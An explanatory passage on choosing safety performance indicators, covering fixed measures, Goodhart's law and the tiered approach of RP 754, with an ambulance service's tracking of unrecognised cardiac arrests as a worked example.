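People also disagree about whether to keep the same measures for years. Fixed measures reveal trends and allow comparisons, but they are more exposed to Goodhart's law. RP 754 deals with this by standardising tiers 1 and 2 across the industry and letting each company choose its own indicators for tiers 3 and 4. The standard tiers also change occasionally. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the third edition, from 2021, made it compulsory to weight events by severity.

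The ambulance service could do much the same, keeping its count of unrecognised arrests as a fixed measure while changing how it checks the safeguard. One year it might review unflagged calls, and the next have actors make test calls without telling dispatchers. When it has to change a fixed measure, it should calculate the old and new versions side by side for at least a few quarters. Suppose it decided in January that dispatchers had recognised an arrest only if they also started resuscitation instructions. Without the old figures, nobody could tell in April whether a higher count meant that dispatchers were missing more arrests or only that the service had become stricter about what it counted as recognised.
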